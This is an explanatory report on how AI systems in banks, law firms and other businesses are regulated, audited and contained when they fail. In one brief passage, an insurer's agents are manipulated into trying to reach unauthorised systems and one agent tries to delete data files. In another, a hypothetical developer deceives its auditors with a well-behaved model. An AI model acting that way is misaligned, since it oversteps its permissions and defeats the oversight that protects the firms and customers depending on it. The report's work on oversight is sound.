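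Examiners are looking at AI anyway. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, six people familiar with the matter said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

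The OCC itself partly filled the gap on 4 November by issuing a framework that helps examiners evaluate AI and agents in banks' routine operations, according to AiSeek's *OCC releases supervisory framework for bank use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank may now have to answer an examiner's questions about its loan agent without knowing what standard the agent has to meet.

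### Canada and the twelve practices

In Canada, by contrast, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, will apply its *Guideline E-23* from 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and match their scrutiny to that risk from design to retirement. A bank that uses the same loan agent in Toronto and New York could therefore have to treat it as a model only in Toronto.

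The Financial Stability Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across an institution and eight on managing each system throughout its life. After a consultation in June, the board added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. One of the report's case studies shows why agents need their own tests. While testing its agents, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

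The June draft gave the most useful advice on opacity. When an institution can't explain a system well enough, the Financial Stability Board suggested compensating controls, such as narrower permitted uses, more testing or closer human review. If those controls don't reduce the risk enough for the institution to accept it, the Board said the institution should consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. The draft also describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently outperform the simpler one it was meant to replace, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use.

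Banks find these practices harder to follow when they use AI from outside suppliers. They told the board that they often know little about a supplier's training data or how the supplier uses the banks' data, yet they remain accountable for the results. Some now read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank approved. Others ask for certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit of how a company manages AI. The certificate can show that a supplier has sensible procedures, but not that its model reads a bank statement correctly.

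The board did not design the practices to address risks from frontier models, the most capable ones, but Orrick (2026) notes that some of them would help institutions respond to those risks.

### Logs and human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mainly by purpose. It lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it covers the loan agent whether or not the agent is generative.

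Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor its operation. Organisations using such systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs could help an auditor reconstruct which services the loan agent consulted, but Article 12 does not require them to include the agent's reasons for recommending refusal. A bad loan can also take years to default, much longer than six months, though financial rules may require a bank to keep its records longer.

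Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may approve in a day, so an overseer who is aware of automation bias can still miss errors if a bank allows only 20 seconds per case.

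These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for listed uses such as credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that have their own safety rules start on 2 August 2028. Even then, developers of credit-scoring systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

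| Rules | Is the loan agent covered? | Binding? | Who has to check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 | No | No | The bank decides |
| Canada's *Guideline E-23* | Yes, from May 2027 | The regulator expects compliance | Reviewers independent of the model's developers, who may work for the bank |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | Yes | No | The bank, in proportion to the risk |
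| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | The developer, with human oversight at the bank |

A list of high-risk uses also leaves a lot out. In the hypothetical chain that began with a change to the dates in a warehouse program, the list would not include the stock-control software. It would not include the agents that sent the breach notices either, because the justice category covers AI that assists courts, not companies' lawyers. The lender's model, which cut credit to businesses, would also be left out because the credit category covers only lending to people. The rules for machinery might cover the parts of the warehouse robots that keep workers safe, but those parts worked properly throughout.

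### Lawyers answer for their tools

Legal regulators mostly hold lawyers responsible for their use of AI rather than regulate the tools. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require, and correct any false statement they have made to a court. Senior lawyers must set policies and supervise how their staff use AI. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. The opinion is advisory and interprets model rules that states have adopted in varying forms.

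English judges reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in *Ayinde v Haringey*, a case about invented citations. They held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure this happens.

A judge can punish a lawyer for a false citation without knowing why the software invented it, which largely avoids the problem of opacity. But the penalty comes after the filing, and only if somebody notices the error. Vaquill has counted hundreds of American decisions against lawyers, which suggests that the threat of punishment is not enough. Inspecting a firm's AI in advance would be difficult, because the records of how its lawyers used the tool contain clients' secrets. Most programmers, by contrast, have no professional licence to lose and no examiners like those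 who inspect banks.

### Four levels of assurance for developers

A bank, a law firm and a software company may all rely on the same AI developer, whose work none of them can inspect. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of AI developers use only public information and products. They propose four levels of assurance, from a few weeks of testing to continuous inspection, each of which would require deeper access than the last.

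| Level | What auditors rely on | What they can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company provides | Properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in the system | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
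| 3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at level 2 | Risks across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous inspection that does not assume the company is honest | Can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ most in what the auditor must take on trust. Suppose a developer gives auditors a well-behaved version of its model and sells customers a different one. An auditor at level 1 might have to accept the developer's word that the two are the same. At level 4, the auditor would need independent evidence of which model the company's computers are running and whether the company is secretly training others. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the technology nor the organisations needed for the top two levels exist yet, and they call for research and pilot audits.

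A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Proposed safeguards include standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. Another proposal is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Comprehension audits of a laboratory's staff are also still only a proposal.

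### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, two leading developers gave outside assessors much more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

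In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With access like this, assessors can answer questions that no outside test could, such as whether staff follow the company's safety policy when a release is late. It seems closest to level 2 of the proposed scale, although the level an audit reaches also depends on what the assessors examine. An agreed scope could leave out the part of the company that has the problem. Also, if OpenAI asked for a two-month delay in publication, readers might get an accurate account of a system that it had since replaced.

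Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a large bank. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is there by agreement and can't order Anthropic to change anything. Redactions can also leave outsiders with little more than the assessors' word, as they did in METR's October study of Anthropic's research. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public sees a redacted version.

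### California, New York and Illinois

State laws give a few of these arrangements legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

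Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

How much those audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditors apply. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests without checking whether they were hard enough. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one. Auditing the framework itself would be more valuable, but that requires a standard the developer did not write. There may also be too few qualified auditors by 2028. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges.

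The fines are small for such companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Being caught may still be expensive, because customers and insurers can read the published frameworks and ask why a company broke its own rules.

### Nobody counts the dependents

Each of these rules covers one organisation, system or use at a time. This works for most faults, but not when many organisations fail at once. The Financial Stability Board advises institutions to manage concentration risk "at the individual financial institution" by recording which AI suppliers they depend on and preparing an alternative.

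Fallback plans that are sensible for each bank can fail when many banks use them at once. Suppose 60 of 100 banks run their loan agents on developer A's model, 20 use developer B's and 20 use others. Each of the 60 names B as its fallback, and each passes its audit. If A's model becomes unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June 2026, B has to serve 80 banks instead of 20. B may not have enough computing power, and an auditor looking at any single bank's file would not have seen the problem.

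Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers, and supervisors combine these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the sector and need direct oversight. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. Supervisors could use the registers to see whether many banks depend on one model, provided each bank knows which model its suppliers use, but not whether law firms and warehouses use it too, because the registers cover only financial firms.

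Audits of developers could supply some of the missing figures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and emergent social harms such as addiction to AI. None is specifically about many customers failing together, but assessors with access to a developer's records could ask how many banks use each version of a model and how quickly they could switch. The developer might not know the whole answer, because it can see how much traffic a customer sends but may not know whether the customer is drafting newsletters or refusing loans. Some of its customers are also cloud companies that resell the model to others. A bank knows what it uses the model for, but not how many other banks use it for the same thing.

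## How can failures be contained when nobody understands the whole?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*). She wants regulators to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses them well. The ideas she raised for study include market-wide trading halts, arrangements for one firm to take over another's basic services, separate fallback systems, and stress tests of many firms at once. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from older technology.

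Containing a failure means limiting the damage before anyone knows the cause. A household fuse cuts the current whether the fault is in the kettle or the wiring. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar proposal from a group in banking, technology and research. Firms would identify the type of failure, look for its visible signals, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. A bank could set a rule, for example, that its loan agent stops whenever refusals double within an hour, even if nobody knows why.

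### Stopping a market

A circuit breaker pauses trading after prices fall by a set amount. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A pause gives people time to find out whether the fall reflects real news or faulty software. During the 2010 flash crash, futures began to recover after a five-second pause.

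However, traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell first, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and so more likely to hit its limit. China's experience seems to fit. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that night. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. But prices were already falling for other reasons, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to the fall.

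The American evidence is more favourable. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall as far as the 13% limit on any of them. A review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. The wider gap between the American limits is a plausible reason for the different outcome. AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect if many of them calculated the same moment to sell. Researchers could test this safely in simulated markets like the one in Project Logos.

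A halt can also disrupt trading that depends on the halted assets. On 24 August 2015, rules applied separately to each security triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 American shares and funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but many could not do so while some of those shares were halted.

It is harder to know when to call a halt outside financial markets, because contract disputes and warehouse deliveries have no equivalent of the share index that everyone watches.

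### Stopping a model

An alternative is to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the control system fails.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act, so noticing the problem takes additional time. The flash crash showed that even 35 seconds can be a long time in finance.

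Stopping thousands of customers' systems would be much harder. OpenAI owns its research computers and knows which jobs are running on them, but a developer may not know what its customers' agents are doing. Customers who run a downloadable model on their own computers would not receive the order to stop. Halting a model also does not undo its actions. If an agent stops after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, someone has to find the money and complete the transfer.

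The safest response to a broken switch also depends on who uses the models. When OpenAI's control system fails, stopping the models mainly delays researchers' work. If customers' systems also stopped whenever the switch failed, one fault could interrupt banks, law firms and warehouses at once. If they kept running, nobody could stop them centrally until engineers repaired the switch.

It is also unclear who could order a halt. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. Many leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

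### Releasing changes in stages

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty change by giving it to a few users first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages for new models. Researchers first contain a model in isolated environments. The company then tests its alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it. Finally, the company adds protections against misuse before releasing the model to the public.

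The same approach works for updates to existing products, but mainly for faults that are common and show up quickly. Suppose a supplier with 10,000 customers gives an update to 100 of them and waits a day (all figures invented). If the update visibly fails for one customer in 50, the trial has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails for one in 1,000, the chance is only 10%. The trial would probably also miss an update that made a bank's agent approve slightly worse loans. Members of the Bank of England's consortium similarly distinguished failures that spread within minutes of an outage from errors that build up slowly across firms. They noted that the slow errors might become apparent only when someone compares several firms.

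Delaying security updates is particularly dangerous. Breeden warned that attackers can study a released patch and find the flaw it fixes. The last customers to receive an update may therefore be in more danger than they were before its release. A supplier might have to stage such an update over hours instead of weeks, and accept a higher risk that the update itself will cause an outage.

### Limiting what an agent may do

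Members of the consortium also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a model's reasoning from the actions that follow. For example, a small program can block a trading model's orders when they break a limit. According to the minutes, members thought the techniques for doing this were increasingly well established.

The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital, which involved no AI, shows why software has to enforce the limits. In August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician missed one of its eight servers when installing new code. An old program on that server began sending unintended orders. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which set off the old program there too. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no automatic control enforced it. An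 enforced limit could have stopped the losses without anyone understanding the bug.

Banks have a financial reason to set such limits. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey told MPs that a bank would probably be liable for everything its AI agent did, because the agent is not a legal person. Bailey stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the question had hardly been tested.

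Limits on individual agents do not limit what the agents do together. If 1,000 firms each let an agent sell up to $1 million of bonds a minute, the agents can sell $1 billion in the same minute without any of them exceeding its limit.

### A backup that fails separately

When an agent fails or hits its limits, something else has to do the work. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day, and its agent is down about one day in 100 (invented figures). Half of these outages come from the foundation model and half from the bank's own software. The bank could build a second agent on the same model with separate software, or use another developer's model.

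| Backup | How often the backup is also down when the main agent fails | Days a year with neither | Applications delayed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, separate software | About half the time | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| Different model, equally reliable | 1 time in 100 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Different model, down five times as often | 1 time in 20 | 0.18 | 180 |

Even the unreliable backup leaves the bank without a working system only a tenth as often as the backup built on the same model as the main system, provided its failures are independent of the main system's.

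A different model may also be less accurate. If the main model gets 2% of applications wrong and the backup gets 4% wrong, the backup will make about 140 mistakes during the three and a half days a year it is in use, compared with about 70 if the main model had handled the same applications. A lender might prefer to let applicants wait a day, but a card payment processor has less choice because shoppers need an answer at once.

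Independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. Most versions rarely failed in a million tests, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of them, far more often than expected by chance. AI models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. If the outages of the two equally reliable agents had a correlation of 0.1, the bank would be without both about one day every two and a half years, instead of one day in 27 years.

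Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. A bank can keep copies of its own programs, but it seldom has a copy of its supplier's model. To rebuild a loan agent this way, it would need a downloadable model or a contract that gave it the supplier's weights in an emergency.

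Backups of either kind are most useful when the main agent visibly stops. If it keeps running but makes bad decisions, the bank has to notice them before it can switch.

Regulators could also encourage diversity across a sector. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that the trade association techUK published a paper in November on how more competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud computing could support financial services. More choice may not produce diversity, because every bank could still choose the same best model. A cap on any model's share of lending would be more direct, but it would push some banks towards less accurate models. Regulators would also have to trace every product to its foundation model, and the consortium's small survey found few alternatives for models and computing power.

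### People as the backup

People can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know the work. If a clerk can process 20 applications a day, the bank would need 50 clerks to replace the agent completely. Most of them would have little to do on the other 361 days. With ten clerks, the bank could handle the most urgent fifth of its applications and delay the rest.

Research on pilots suggests which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read the instruments, even if they had seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An underwriter might likewise remember how to fill in every form but struggle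 to notice implausible accounts.

A 2025 study of four clinics in Poland found a similar problem with AI. Before the clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. In the months afterward, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

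The bank could reduce the cost of idle staff by sending a random tenth of each day's applications to people. This would give five clerks regular practice and let the bank continually compare their decisions with the agent's. But the clerks would be slower, so some applicants would wait longer just because they were randomly selected.

### Rehearsing a failure with many firms

Breeden's example of firms covering for one another is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. In 2022 Ukrainian banks set up a shared network of branches with backup power and communications, so that people could still get cash and basic services during wartime blackouts. Customers could also use other banks' cash machines. This arrangement would be much less useful if the bank stepping in relied on the same model that had failed. Banks would also have to make some of their systems compatible, which could give them more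 flaws in common.

Firms can find such problems in advance with a joint stress test. In the Bank of England's system-wide exercises, firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others said, and then answer again. This can reveal that 20 firms all plan to sell the same bonds to one another. Bailey told MPs that an earlier exercise had led the Bank to consider new rules for short-term loans secured on government bonds. Randall Kroszner, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said firms were keen to take part because the results showed them which trades many other firms might also be making.

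A firm that uses AI agents may not know how they would respond, so a questionnaire is not enough. The Bank would have to run the agents themselves in a simulated market, as its research with other central banks is starting to do. Members of the consortium preferred war games that explore many possible failures over forecasts of one particular disaster. Neither method requires anyone to explain how an agent's model works, but the agents would have to behave in the simulation as they do in real trading.

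### Was Britain ready?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and urged the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under regulatory oversight by the end of the year.

Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected the charge in April, listing surveys, roundtables, guidance on model risk and research on herding among AI agents. It also cited evidence that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that the risk could rise quickly. The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable and said it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate AI test. Bruce reported for Reuters that the committee's chair, Meg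 Hillier, replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed her criticism at the Treasury's "apparent inertia".

The argument resumed in July, when the MP Bobby Dean asked Bailey what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey answered that the speed of progress had surprised the AI companies too. He distinguished the new danger of cyberattacks from the risks of banks' own AI, and said that agents for trading were still "more talk than actuality".

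The Bank had done more than wait, but most of the work it listed was gathering information or advising firms. The committee's case became stronger in June, when Breeden herself asked whether rules that treat all technologies alike were still enough.

A 2023 law allows the UK Treasury to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for the next 18 months. In that period, a cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

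The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, says regulators can collect information, assess the companies' resilience and enforce rules. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says they can also require the companies to test their response to disruptive scenarios and report incidents to regulators and affected firms. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

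None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, so the Treasury has met only the cloud half of the committee's request. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic for British finance, which need not include those models. It also does not protect law firms or warehouses. Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of the scheme, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). From 2027 financial firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. That should make it easier to count how many firms depend on each supplier.

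### Auditing a whole population of models

Two banks can name different suppliers and still make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues' proposal to audit the correlation across many models would measure this directly. A regulator could send the same test cases, with known answers, to the AI systems that many banks actually use, and count how many systems get each case wrong. If there are N systems, each wrong with probability p, and every pair of systems has correlation ρ between its errors, then

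Variance of the number wrong = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose 50 banks use systems that each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the variance in the number of banks that get a case wrong would be about 2.4. Suppose the regulator finds a variance of 14. That is 5.9 times as large, so ρ is (5.9 − 1)/49, or 0.1. Even with ρ this small, ten or more banks will sometimes get the same case wrong, which would happen about once in 6,000 cases if their errors were independent.

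Part of the correlation may come from cases that are hard for anybody. The regulator should therefore give the same cases to human underwriters working separately, and see whether the AI systems fail together more often than the humans do. It would need new cases for each test, because suppliers could train their models on the old ones.

A bank and a law firm use AI for different decisions, so an auditor cannot give their systems exactly the same test. But the auditor could plant the same flaw, such as an ambiguous date or a forged court judgment, in documents suited to each system and see whether both accept it. Even a well-designed test would find only the shared weaknesses that someone thought to check for.

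Reports of real failures could reveal other failures. Members of the Bank's consortium suggested a standard format for AI incident reports, and voluntary reporting of AI systems' outputs so that firms could be compared. To be useful across sectors, a report would need to name the model and its version, the software around it, the time of the failure, and the organisations that received the output. In the hypothetical warehouse failure, if the warehouses, their customers and the lender all had to report which company's records had triggered their actions, an investigator could trace the failure to the stock-control program.

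Companies may be reluctant to report mistakes to a body that can fine them. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and others. Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, another gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified. The country's AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to study such reports, but it is not a regulator, and developers currently cooperate with it voluntarily.
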